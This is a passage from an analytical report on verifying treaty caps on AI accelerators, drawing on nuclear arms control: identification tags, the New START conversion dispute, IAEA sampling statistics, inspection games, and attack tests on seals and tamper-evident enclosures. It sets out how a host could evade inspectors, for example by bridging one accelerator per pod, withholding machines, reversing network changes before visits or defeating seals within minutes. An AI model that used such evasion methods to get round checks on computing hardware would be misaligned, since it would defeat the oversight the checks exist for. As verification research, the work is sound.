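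*Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) says that Sandia designed the tags to resist copying and transfer even if a very determined adversary controlled them for several years. The published figures do not fully test this goal. Hill and colleagues set the threshold on their later reader so that it would wrongly reject a genuine tag, or accept a different one, less than once in a million readings. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred full checks of 10,000 tags would produce a false alarm. This error rate covers accidental confusion between honestly made tags and does not measure a well-equipped forger's chance of success. *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags*, a presentation by Smartt (2014), says that tags need continuous improvement to keep up with adversaries' technical advances.

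The contractor produced ten prototype reading systems. Hill and colleagues considered them suitable for field use after minor modifications to eight of them, and the Defense Nuclear Agency archived them. Sandia kept working on the tag, and Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues describe the current generation as robust, cheap and highly secure. Its standard reader has to dock with a frame around the tag, so they have also been developing a contactless reader. No arms-control treaty appears to have used the tag on weapons.

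Several rival tags had trouble producing the same reading twice. One used ultrasound to record the internal structure of a missile's casing, so nothing would have to be attached. The patterns were unique in tests, but a slight error in positioning the scanner could make a genuine item look like a different one. Another used a group of diodes that gave off a characteristic radio signal, but temperature changes altered the signal more than the software could correct. A third compared microscope images of printed labels, but the inspector had to judge subtle differences by eye. Physical fingerprints of chips could have the same problems, because an accelerator's temperature and voltage change with use and its circuits age.

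Hill and colleagues also considered equipment covered by the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters. There were tens of thousands of these items, so they are closer in number to accelerators than missiles are. A 1991 study by the contractor concluded that tagging a large share of the equipment in operational units would be impractical and probably impossible to negotiate. It recommended recording serial numbers when ground equipment was destroyed or converted, and reserving tags for combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

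The contractor also studied something close to a capability cap. The US government thought START might limit the production of certain rocket motors, so the contractor looked for ways to seal the pits in which factories cast them. One option was a seal that restricted the size of motor a pit could produce. The contractor preferred to close the lid with two seals of different types and monitor both by secure video. This would have prevented any use of the pit, and it is easier to check that a pit is unused than that it is making only small motors.

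A later project in the United States developed a "buddy tag", which never touches the weapon. The host receives one tag for each item it is allowed to own and must keep the tags with the items. Once inspectors announce a visit to a site, the host may not move the tags there, and motion sensors in the tags show whether it has. Any item at the site without a tag is then evidence that the host owns more than it declared. The project got as far as a prototype and initial tests. The method could suit a secretive host with accelerators to declare, but it would only establish how many there were, not whether the host had removed the cap from some of them.

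### Converted launch tubes and bombers

New START allowed a country to remove a launcher or bomber from its total without destroying it, by converting the launcher so that it could no longer launch long-range missiles or the bomber so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), the rules for conversion and elimination were far less demanding than those in START I and gave both countries much more flexibility. Russia had reportedly complained about the cost of the older procedures.

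In the treaty's first year, the US Air Force held an exhibition to show Russia that the B-1B bomber could no longer carry nuclear weapons. It had welded metal sleeves into the fittings for cruise-missile pylons and removed the electrical connectors for nuclear weapons from the bomb bays. One exhibition was enough for the whole type because the Air Force had converted every B-1B in the same way. Inspectors could see the changes and understand why they mattered.

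The disputed conversions affected only part of a fleet. The US Navy converted four launch tubes on each of its 14 submarines armed with Trident II missiles. It removed the gas generators that eject a missile from the tube and bolted the covers shut. The treaty's Protocol also allowed a more drastic method, making the tube too short or narrow for the smallest missile the country's submarines carried. The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers, apparently by removing the equipment that connects and arms nuclear weapons, and kept the rest of the fleet nuclear.

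Both countries had to meet the treaty's limits by 5 February 2018. Russia declared that it had done so, but complained that the United States had converted some of its launchers and bombers in a way that Russia could not confirm. In October the Russian foreign ministry put the numbers at 56 Trident II launchers and 41 B-52Hs, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (2018). The figures were not in dispute, and *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, also gives 41 converted B-52Hs.

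US compliance with the treaty depended on whether the conversions were valid. In February 2018 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. Counting the 97 converted items would have brought the total to 897. Russia also objected to the exclusion of four silos, which the United States had left out because it used them only for training and said they could not launch a missile. Counting those as well would have brought the total to 901.

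Russia objected mainly that the United States could reverse the work on the launch tubes by fitting new gas generators and unbolting the covers. The United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia had the right to inspect the tubes for as long as the treaty was in force.

The Protocol's text gave some support to both sides. It let a country choose among several conversion procedures, including removing parts of the launch system, but required the country to carry out the conversion in a way that let the other side confirm the result. If the result was ambiguous, the country had to give a demonstration, but the Protocol did not say what would happen if the demonstration failed to convince the other side. Bombers posed a harder problem, because no bomber conversion is entirely irreversible and inspectors have difficulty confirming that equipment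 is absent from a complicated aircraft.

In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that they agreed to disagree, but they never issued one. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021 without resolving the matter. Both countries had suspended inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped supplying data. In December 2023 the Deep Cuts Commission still treated the conversions as an open issue. The U.S. State Department (2025) said it could not certify Russia's own compliance at the end of 2024.

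New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026), an AFP news report, quotes a White House spokesperson who knew of no agreement to keep observing the treaty's terms. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the limits in place and the United States had declined. Neither government appears to have announced a settlement of the conversion dispute. The American argument had depended on inspections that had not taken place for almost six years, largely because Russia had refused them.

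### Comparing missiles with chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes the most detailed case that this experience can help with AI. Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties between the two largest nuclear powers, and nuclear test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of treaty had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker, earlier systems failed. Iraq, for example, came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, because the inspectors concentrated on the facilities it had declared.

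From this, Baker concluded that the main difficulties of verifying an AI treaty through hardware could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. States had already accepted inspectors near very sensitive places, including missile bases. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as inspecting civil nuclear facilities, or less. The conclusion depends on substantial preparation, and above all on secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they compute. Those methods are missing for capped accelerators. Baker's study is therefore better evidence that states might let inspectors in than that the inspectors could recognise an altered chip. A record of no known failures also does not rule out undiscovered violations.

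*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about the comparison. It argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. A cap avoids part of this objection, because link speed is a physical quantity and inspectors would not have to judge how a model behaves. They would still need to know whether the link could run faster after they left.

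The most obvious difference is the number of items to inspect. The United States and Russia together had about 1,600 launchers and bombers under New START, while the hypothetical data centre has 10,000 accelerators in one place. If an inspector needed five minutes to read each tag, a full check would take 833 hours, or about two weeks for a team of ten working six hours a day. It would probably take longer, because heat sinks cover the packages of most data-centre accelerators, and a technician would have to shut down the server and remove them. Inspectors could check a sample instead, but a tag is useful only on machines they have already visited to record a baseline.

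New START could rely on serial numbers painted by the host because the weapons it covered are large and need submarines, silos and airfields that satellites can see. A Trident II missile, for example, is over 13 metres long. A technician can carry an accelerator in one hand, and no satellite can distinguish a capped one from an uncapped one. Inspectors at Votkinsk could concentrate on railcars large enough to hold a missile, but at a data centre every toolbox and delivery carton might contain an uncapped accelerator. Gate monitoring would probably work better at the factories that package and assemble accelerators, where inspectors could record each one before the host took possession.

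The low price of an accelerator helps the host more than the inspector. A data-centre accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a long-range missile costs tens of millions. Because a single missile can carry several warheads, inspectors can justify considerable effort on each one. A single accelerator has almost no strategic importance, yet about 78 altered ones might be enough to connect the whole data centre. The host can also practise on spare accelerators without being noticed, which it could hardly do with missiles or submarines.

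Missiles also stay in service for decades, while accelerators fail and need replacing. If 5 per cent of the hypothetical 10,000 failed each year, the host would install about ten new ones a week. The paperwork would be manageable, since the United States and Russia exchanged around 2,100 notifications a year under New START. Getting a baseline for each replacement before it entered a classified site would be harder, but without one the host could bring in altered accelerators as ordinary spare parts.

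A reflective particle tag would stop the host from copying a label, but its value on a chip would depend heavily on where it was placed. A tag on the board would not reveal that the host had swapped the package. A tag on the package's lid would identify only the lid, which a skilled workshop might move to another package. A tag across the join between lid and package would give better evidence that nobody had opened the package, if the tag survived years of heating and cooling. Chip fingerprints could remove this uncertainty by identifying the silicon itself.

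Inspectors could also see the features that nuclear treaties limited. They could look into a launch tube, count the objects on top of a missile or examine the fittings on a bomber. Many accelerator caps are hidden in the package or the firmware, and inspectors can see only the current position of a network switch. An exhibition like the one for the B-1B would be useful only if the maker could show experts how the cap worked on one accelerator and inspectors could then recognise it on others.

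The two methods for converting a submarine tube correspond roughly to two kinds of cap. Designing the die without fast links is like making the tube too narrow for a missile, because both would need rebuilding before they could do the forbidden job. Limiting the network around unmodified accelerators is like removing the gas generators, because the capability remains and the host only has to put back what it took out. But refitting a submarine tube would take far longer than reconnecting a network cable.

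A reversible cap can still be worth having, but the other side needs continuous access, or a record it trusts, for as long as the cap matters. If inspections stop during a political crisis, confidence in a network limit could disappear the same day, while confidence that a die lacks fast links would decline much more slowly. Negotiators who accepted a reversible cap would need to state this dependence on access or records in the agreement. They would also need to decide in advance what evidence confirms a cap and whether an accelerator counts as uncapped while the two sides disagree. New START left both questions open for the Trident tubes, and the two sides argued over them for eight years without settling them.

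## How many machines have to be examined

Checking all 10,000 accelerators in the hypothetical data centre would take a team of inspectors weeks, so they would test a random sample instead. Nuclear inspectors have done this for decades, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has published its methods. The same arithmetic works for accelerators, but the sample size depends mostly on how many altered accelerators would matter, which is much harder to determine.

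### The sampling formula

Suppose the host has altered d of its N accelerators and inspectors pick n at random. Any particular accelerator stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d altered ones stay out is therefore about

(1 − n/N)^d

This slightly overstates the host's chances, because inspectors never pick the same machine twice. The exact figure comes from the hypergeometric distribution and is the product of d fractions: (N − n)/N, (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. If inspectors will accept a chance β of missing every altered machine, they set the simpler expression equal to β and solve for n:

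n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA's technical manual on safeguards statistics uses this formula and rounds the result up. In one of its examples, a plant holds 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium. To divert 1,500 kilograms, a host would have to empty 75 items. Inspectors who examined 470 items would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the emptied ones. The manual also gives a closer approximation, n ≈ ½(1 − β^(1/d))(2N − d + 1), for cases where the host has altered a large share of the items.

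The table gives the simpler formula's results for 10,000 accelerators, rounded to three significant figures. These results assume that the test always identifies an altered accelerator.

| Altered accelerators | Tests for a 50% chance of detection | Tests for 90% | Tests for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| 100 | 69 | 228 | 295 |
| 78 (one per pod) | 88 | 291 | 377 |
| 16 | 424 | 1,340 | 1,710 |
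| 10 | 670 | 2,060 | 2,590 |

Inspectors need roughly ten times as many tests for each tenfold fall in the number of altered accelerators. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single altered machine among 10,000, they would have to examine 9,500. If the host altered 1 per cent of the machines, the required sample would rise only from 295 at a site with 10,000 accelerators to 299 at a site with 100,000.

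A 95 per cent chance of detection is a high target by nuclear standards. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives 20, 50 and 90 per cent as common levels. A much lower chance might deter a host with a lot to lose. If the host's losses would be nine times its possible gain, it breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of detection. Inspectors would reach that level against 78 altered accelerators by testing only 14. But their estimate of the host's gains and losses could be wrong, which is a good reason to aim higher.

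### How many altered accelerators would matter

IAEA planners can calculate d by dividing a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, by the amount in each item. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr describe the agency's measure of performance as the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an expert advisory group spent several years considering how to quantify the agency's objective, including the significant quantity and the acceptable risk of a false alarm.

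AI has no agreed significant quantity. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months, but this definition sets the scope of their study and isn't a military threshold. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya asks readers what scale of covert evasion would have serious consequences and leaves the question open.

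Suppose negotiators decided that the smallest cluster that mattered was 2,000 linked accelerators. If the host had to unlock all 2,000, inspectors would need 15 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding an unlocked one. But 2,000 accelerators fill about 16 pods, and the host might be able to link these with one bridge each. Inspectors would then need about 1,710 tests for the same chance of finding one of the 16 altered machines. A single bridge could probably carry a pod's traffic, because Scher and Thiergart's reduced figure of 13.1 megabytes per second for a pod is about a tenth of what an ordinary gigabit Ethernet cable can carry.

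The same violation could therefore require 15 tests or 1,710, depending on how the cap works. This gives negotiators a strong reason to prefer a cap that one altered accelerator cannot defeat for its whole pod. Placing the limit in the network equipment also reduces the number of items to check. The data centre would have about 78 capped connections, and inspectors could examine all of them, though they would still have to look for other ways out of each pod.

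### Tests that miss altered machines

Inspectors can pick an altered accelerator and still fail to recognise it. The IAEA calls the chance of picking an altered item the selection probability, and the chance of recognising it the identification probability. If a test recognises an altered accelerator with probability p, each one escapes a sample of n from N machines with probability 1 − pn/N, so inspectors have to divide the original sample size by p. If the test works half the time, the sample needed when 100 accelerators are altered rises from 295 to about 590. If only ten are altered, a test that works a quarter of the time would give just under a 95 per cent chance of detection even if inspectors used it on all 10,000 machines.

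Doubling the sample helps only if the test misses at random. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption for the agency's formula. The assumption may be a poor one for accelerators, because a host would probably alter all its bridges in the same way. If inspectors believe there is a 50 per cent chance that their test can detect the host's method at all, testing more machines cannot raise the probability of detection above 50 per cent. They would do better to add a different kind of test.

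Bevill and colleagues also assume that the host will alter whichever number of items is hardest to detect. A nuclear operator can remove a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many, and the small losses may be indistinguishable from measurement error. Under IAEA procedure, an item counts as defective when its measurement differs from the declared value by more than three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the measurement error).

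The corresponding trick with accelerators would be to run every link slightly faster than the cap allows. With a cap as tight as Scher and Thiergart's, exceeding it by 15 per cent on every link would hardly speed up training. A mild cap, such as the one on Nvidia's A800, would leave much less room for measurement error.

### False alarms

Tests also raise alarms about machines that nobody has altered. If this happens in 1 per cent of tests, a visit to an honest host with 295 tests will produce about three false alarms on average, and there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one. If the host had altered 100 accelerators, the same visit would produce about six alarms on average, half of them genuine, so the number of alarms alone would be a poor guide to whether the host was cheating.

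Inspectors can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger discrepancy before they flag an item, but they will then miss more alterations. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the IAEA's three-standard-deviation rule wrongly flags about 0.13 per cent of unaltered items, which brings the chance of a false alarm in 295 tests down to about a third. But inspectors using that rule will miss an alteration that shifts the reading by three standard deviations half the time. Under a rule with 1 per cent false alarms, they would miss it only about a quarter of the time.

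Testing each failed machine a second time is often a better solution. *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019) describes IAEA plans in which inspectors investigate further any item that raises an alarm. If each test had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, a machine would raise two false alarms in a row once in 10,000 times, and about 3 per cent of visits with 295 tests would produce such a pair. But an accelerator that fails because it has aged will probably fail the second test too.

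Cankaya warns that false alarms could undermine an agreement in two ways. A host has less to fear from detection if it can plausibly dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, and inspectors who treat every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The parties need to measure the false-alarm rate on unaltered machines before the first inspection and to agree on how to resolve alarms.

### Racks, pods and sites

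A simple random sample gives the same chance of detection wherever the host has put its altered machines. Inspectors can sometimes do better by taking account of how the machines are grouped. If each rack holds 72 accelerators, the data centre needs 139 racks, with room for 10,008. If the host has altered every accelerator in one rack, inspectors who test one accelerator from each rack are certain to find an altered one. If they draw 139 accelerators at random from the whole site, their chance is only about 64 per cent.

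Even if the inspectors had guessed wrongly and the host had spread the same 72 alterations over 72 racks, one test per rack would succeed almost exactly as often as the random draw.

Inspectors need a different plan to find bridges, because a host that wants to link every pod must alter something in every pod. Testing five accelerators in each of the 78 pods would take 390 tests and give about a 95 per cent chance of finding a bridge. Testing all 128 accelerators in one pod would be certain to find the bridge there. If the host had bridged only half the pods, inspectors would need to test five whole pods, or 640 accelerators, to have at least a 95 per cent chance, compared with about 740 accelerators in a simple random sample. Testing a few whole pods would probably miss alterations that were all in one pod, so inspectors might also test one board from every rack. The IAEA glossary lists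 two-stage plans for a similar purpose, where items such as fuel assemblies are grouped in baskets.

A state with several capped data centres could also divide its alterations among them. The IAEA manual shows that if inspectors take a large enough sample at each location to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion were all of it there, their overall chance of detection stays at about 95 per cent however the host divides it. In three trial divisions, the chance of missing everything was between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent. The manual also gives sample sizes from a game-theoretic method, in which the host picks its best plan and the inspectors their best reply, and these are almost the same.

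Bevill and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they included measurement error and sampled three stocks of uranium at a hypothetical enrichment plant. The host's best plan was to take nearly all the material from one cylinder of enriched uranium and make up the shortage from the depleted stock, which gave inspectors only an 11.2 per cent chance of detecting the theft. A host with several types of capped accelerator could likewise put its few bridges in the types that inspectors sampled least or had the weakest tests for.

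### Who draws the sample, and when

These figures assume that the host can neither predict nor influence the sample. If it knew the serial numbers a day in advance, it could replace any altered machine on the list. If it could withhold 1 per cent of its accelerators on security grounds, it could hide all 78 bridges, and inspectors would find none of them, however large the sample. Inspectors would therefore need another way to check any withheld machine soon afterwards. Picking every fifth machine, which the IAEA calls systematic sampling, would be easy to predict unless inspectors chose the starting point at random.

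The host might also suspect inspectors of pretending to draw at random while steering towards a machine that interested their intelligence service. The two sides could avoid this by drawing the sample together. Each would commit to a secret number, for example in a sealed envelope, and then they would reveal both numbers and combine them to generate the list. Neither side could control the result as long as the other had chosen its number at random. They should do this on site, after the host has stopped all movements of hardware, and reveal each location only when inspectors are ready to go there.

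Several IAEA inspection methods would also be useful at data centres. The agency can choose inspection dates at random, give short notice or arrive unannounced. At some fuel fabrication plants, operators regularly submit operating data to an electronic "mailbox" without knowing when the next inspection will come. A data centre could submit a daily record of which accelerator was in which slot, so that it could not rewrite the list when inspectors arrived. The agency also inspects several sites at about the same time, because an operator might otherwise move material between them so that inspectors count it twice. A host could move unaltered accelerators between sites in the same way.

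Inspectors can build up a large sample over several small visits. If they tested 32 randomly chosen accelerators each month, they would have about a 22 per cent chance per visit of finding at least one of 78 bridges, and a 95 per cent chance over a year. That is 384 tests, close to the 377 needed in a single visit. But a host could finish a three-month training run after only three visits, when the chance of detection would be about 53 per cent. To reach 95 per cent within three months, inspectors would have to test about 130 accelerators a month. The calculation assumes that the alterations stay in place. More frequent sampling will not by itself reveal a firmware or network change that the host reverses before each visit.

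### Inspection games

Inspectors with only a few visits a year also have to decide when to make them, knowing that the host is watching. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) treats this problem as a game between two players with opposing interests, unlike factory quality control, where nobody is trying to evade the inspector.

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, proposed one of the best-known versions of the inspection game in 1962. The inspector has fewer visits than there are periods. The host can count the visits and may cheat in one period, and the inspector catches it only by visiting in that period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution, which is easiest to see with one visit and two months. Suppose again that the host gains 1 from successful cheating and loses 9 if caught. If the inspector visits in the first month, the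 host can cheat safely in the second. So the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with a probability of only 1 in 11, and otherwise to save the visit for the second month.

The host then gains the same on average whichever month it chooses. If it cheats at once, it succeeds ten times in 11 and is caught once, for an average gain of 1/11. If it waits, it can cheat safely only when the inspector has already used the visit, which again gives 1/11. For three visits over 12 months, von Stengel's formula gives a chance of about 9 per cent that a visit falls in the first month, and an expected gain for the host of about 6.6 per cent of the gain from successful cheating.

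The inspector can do better by announcing a random schedule and keeping to it. Von Stengel shows that the host then does best to obey the rules as long as any visits remain. Fixed annual quotas like those in New START have a drawback, because a host that has received its last visit of the year knows it will not be inspected again until the next year. If there were instead a small, constant chance of a visit every day, the host could never rule out another inspection.

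Dresher's game fits caps that a host can lift and restore without trace, such as a switch in the network. An inspector may still find the damage from an edited fuse a year later, so the game understates the chance of detecting that violation. It also overstates how reliable visits are, because it assumes that an inspector who arrives in the right period always detects the violation.

In other models, the inspector tries to shorten the time between the start of cheating and its discovery, and the host tries to lengthen it. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) develops such a game in which both sides can adjust their plans as they go, and Avenhaus and Krieger's book includes versions with false alarms and missed violations. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) sets a critical time for detection at sites that store many identical items, probably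 the closest match to a data centre. For accelerators, the critical time might be the length of the shortest training run that matters. The best timing of visits in these models depends on technical quantities such as the chance of detection. Predicting whether the host will cheat also requires political judgements about what each side stands to gain and lose.

### Cheap tests on many machines, destructive tests on few

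Inspectors can use different tests on different machines in the sample. The IAEA's nested plans divide a sample among two or three methods and use the most precise one as little as possible. Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty of non-destructive measurements at roughly 1 to 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 to 1 per cent for laboratory analysis of material taken from an item. In the hypothetical plant studied by Bevill and colleagues, inspectors checked 25 of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium with a rough method, 12 with a better one and seven with the most precise.

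The most thorough test of an accelerator involves taking the chip apart to examine its circuits. Doing this to 377 accelerators would cost the host at least several million dollars. Destroying 30 would be more acceptable, but the chance of finding one of 78 bridges would be only about 21 per cent. Destructive tests are therefore a poor way to look for a few machines that the host has altered after delivery.

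Dismantling chips in a laboratory works best for checking how the factory made them. If the maker left a fast link enabled in every chip of a batch, a laboratory could discover this from a single chip, provided it knew what to look for. If half the batch had the flaw, a random sample of five chips would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one flawed chip. Inspectors could therefore dismantle a handful of chips from each batch and use a cheap, non-destructive test on several hundred installed accelerators. The cheap test would have to show that the installed chips belong to the same batch and that nobody has altered them since they were made.

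## How well seals and tamper-evident enclosures withstand attack

Checking seals is one of the cheapest tests inspectors could use on several hundred installed accelerators. Each seal takes minutes to check, and the check reveals nothing about the workload. But researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, defeated all 244 types of seal they studied closely, most within about two minutes. Enclosures that measure their own condition are harder to open unnoticed, but nobody appears to have published an attack test of one on a working data-centre accelerator.

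Even a perfect seal would show only that nobody has opened a door, lid or connector since the last inspection. It would not reveal whether a host had loaded different firmware over the network.

### How inspectors check a seal

For decades the IAEA's standard seal has been a metal capsule about the size of a coin. The inspector threads a wire through the lid or door, fastens the ends inside the capsule and snaps it shut. The inner surfaces carry random marks, which the agency photographs before it issues the seal. At a later visit the inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal and sends the old one to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Staff there look for damage and compare the marks with the photographs. The marks also identify the individual seal, so a host cannot simply replace it with a new one of the same model.

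The result arrives long after the inspector has left the site. In the early 2020s the agency introduced a successor, the field-verifiable passive seal, which inspectors can check on the spot with a handheld reader. At a data centre, a quick result would let inspectors isolate a suspect server before the host had time to restore it.

Other seals use a loop of optical fibre instead of a wire. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, describes two kinds. A passive seal uses a bundle of fibres. The inspector photographs the end of the bundle when fitting the seal and again at each visit, and the pictures differ if someone has cut or replaced the bundle. An electronic seal sends pulses of light round the loop and registers a break when a pulse fails to return. The IAEA's electronic seals also record when the loop was open, so inspectors can compare the record with the host's repair log.

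Any of these would fit the door of a server rack or the handles of a server. The inspector would still have to check that nobody could get in through the back panel or the cable openings.

### Attack tests at Los Alamos

Most public evidence about the strength of seals comes from Roger Johnston, a physicist who led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos from 1992 and later a similar team at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005) counts a seal as defeated only if the attacker removes it and then reattaches it or attaches a counterfeit without being detected. Cutting a seal off does not count, because the next inspector will see that it is missing.

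*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early study by Johnston and Garcia, reports 132 successful attacks on 94 seal designs, with at least one on each design. The attacks took 4.3 minutes on average, and the longest took just over two hours. All of them used tools and supplies that one person could carry and the public could buy.

Johnston's 2006 article covers 244 designs. Half protected things the team considered critical, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards. The team again defeated every one, without needing the advanced equipment available at a national laboratory.

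| Result for 244 seal designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Supplies for each later attack on the same type | 62 cents | 5 cents |

Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. On average, an extra dollar spent on a seal added 0.3 seconds to the time it took to defeat. Electronic seals were not substantially more secure than mechanical ones either. They have more parts to attack, and Johnston found that inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal showed obvious signs of tampering.

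In the hypothetical data centre, a host that wanted one bridge in each of the 78 pods would have to open at least 78 servers. One practised person, taking the average of 1.4 minutes per seal, could defeat the seals in less than two hours. Altering the accelerators would take far longer, so the seals would add almost nothing to the work the violation requires.

These averages reflect how owners used the seals as well as the seals themselves, because the team judged each attack against the inspection procedure for that seal, and many of those procedures were poor. The times are also for an attacker who has already practised, and practising often took much longer than devising the attack. Johnston says that sponsors of such assessments rarely pay for the last stages, when the team would rigorously test its attacks and the countermeasures. The published figures therefore do not show how often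 a well-trained inspector would have noticed an attack. They are also about 20 years old and predate the IAEA's field-verifiable seal, for which no comparable public test seems to exist.

### Training inspectors

According to Johnston, about 60 per cent of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and another 30 per cent had more complicated ones. Most of these were changes to the way people install and check seals. For example, inspectors can compare a seal with an unused one of the same type, but few have an unused seal with them. But the team found up to six ways to defeat a given seal, and a host needs only one, so countering 90 per cent of the attacks would not secure 90 per cent of the seals.

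The larger problem is expertise. According to Johnston, an inspector has to know the particular seal's weaknesses and look for signs of the most likely attacks. This takes extensive training and practice, which few organisations will pay for even where security matters a great deal. Manufacturers have little interest in helping, because explaining what to look for would mean admitting their products' weaknesses.

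General experience in tamper detection is not enough to detect tampering reliably. At a conference on seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection specialists to identify which food and drug packages had been opened and reclosed. An undergraduate had prepared the packages quickly with ordinary materials, yet the specialists did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is weaker than a safeguards seal, but the specialists knew that some of the packages had been opened, and a treaty inspector usually would not know that about the seals being inspected.

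Inspectors can also be too suspicious. In another of the team's experiments, volunteers compared genuine impressions of clay seals with counterfeits. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called far too many of the seals fake even though the team had told them that counterfeits were a small minority. An inspector who mistook a genuine seal for a fake at a classified data centre would be wrongly accusing the host of breaking a treaty. Before the first visit, the parties would need to test inspectors on a mixture of intact and defeated seals to measure how often they miss tampering and how often they report it falsely.

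Johnston blames the weakness of ordinary seals on the way they store evidence. After someone opens the container, the seal has to preserve a sign of the opening until an inspector arrives, perhaps months later, and the attacker has all that time to hide or erase it. Johnston's team built prototype seals that instead hold a secret code, which the inspector stores at the start and the seal erases as soon as it detects an opening. To hide the opening, the attacker then has to guess the code. The chance of guessing correctly is one in 65,536 for a two-byte code and about one in 4.3 billion for a four-byte code.

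One prototype seal, with less than $8 worth of parts, sits inside the container and shows a code that changes every minute in a way only the inspectors can predict. An inspector who has to report the code to headquarters cannot falsely claim to have checked the seal. The odds of guessing the code apply only if the sensor detects the opening and the attacker cannot read the code beforehand, and Johnston expects that attackers will always find a way to defeat any seal. A host with classified servers would also have to accept a foreign electronic device inside the rack.

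### Covers and housings that measure themselves

A self-measuring enclosure makes the whole surface part of the seal. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, built such a cover from flexible circuit board, an ordinary commercial material. It protects a group of chips on a board as follows:

1. A fine mesh of electrodes runs through the cover.
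2. At start-up, a circuit underneath checks the mesh for broken or touching electrodes.
3. The circuit measures the capacitances between the electrodes, which differ slightly from one cover to the next because of manufacturing variation.
4. It converts the pattern into a cryptographic key, which the protected device needs in order to decrypt its own data.

A hole in the cover changes the pattern, so the circuit can no longer produce the key. An inspector could test whether the device can still produce the key by sending it a random number to sign. The cover needs no battery, because damage done while the power is off is still there when the device next starts. The team measured 115 covers and tested them against physical attacks and changing conditions.

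The main difficulty is that temperature and age also change the capacitances. The circuit therefore has to accept small differences, and an attacker can try to keep the damage within that tolerance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes other limits of keys made this way. Producing the key might take seconds, which could be too slow to stop an attack on a running device. The key then passes along wires and through temporary storage, where a well-equipped laboratory might read it. The host could then alter the accelerator and give the correct answer from a copy of the key.

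A second approach uses radio waves to detect objects entering an enclosure. Staat and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, placed antennas inside a closed metal case and monitored the signals between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a foreign object changes the received signal. Under ideal conditions, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it had entered 16 millimetres. In a running 19-inch server, where fans turn and temperatures vary, the needle had to be 1 millimetre thick and inserted 40 millimetres, but the system detected these insertions reliably over ten days.

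This is the published result closest to what an inspector would need at a data centre, because it comes from a standard server in operation. But Petrie and Aarne note that the team tried only metallic probes. Plastic or ceramic tools usually disturb radio waves less. A host that altered a chip and then closed the case would also have to restore the original signal closely enough to avoid detection, and tests with needles do not measure how hard that would be.

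Ten days is also a short time to measure false alarms. The hypothetical data centre has 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each. Even if one server produced no false alarms in ten days, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a day, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the whole site would have about 375 false alarms a day. To limit the site to one a week, each server could produce only one false alarm every 24 years on average.

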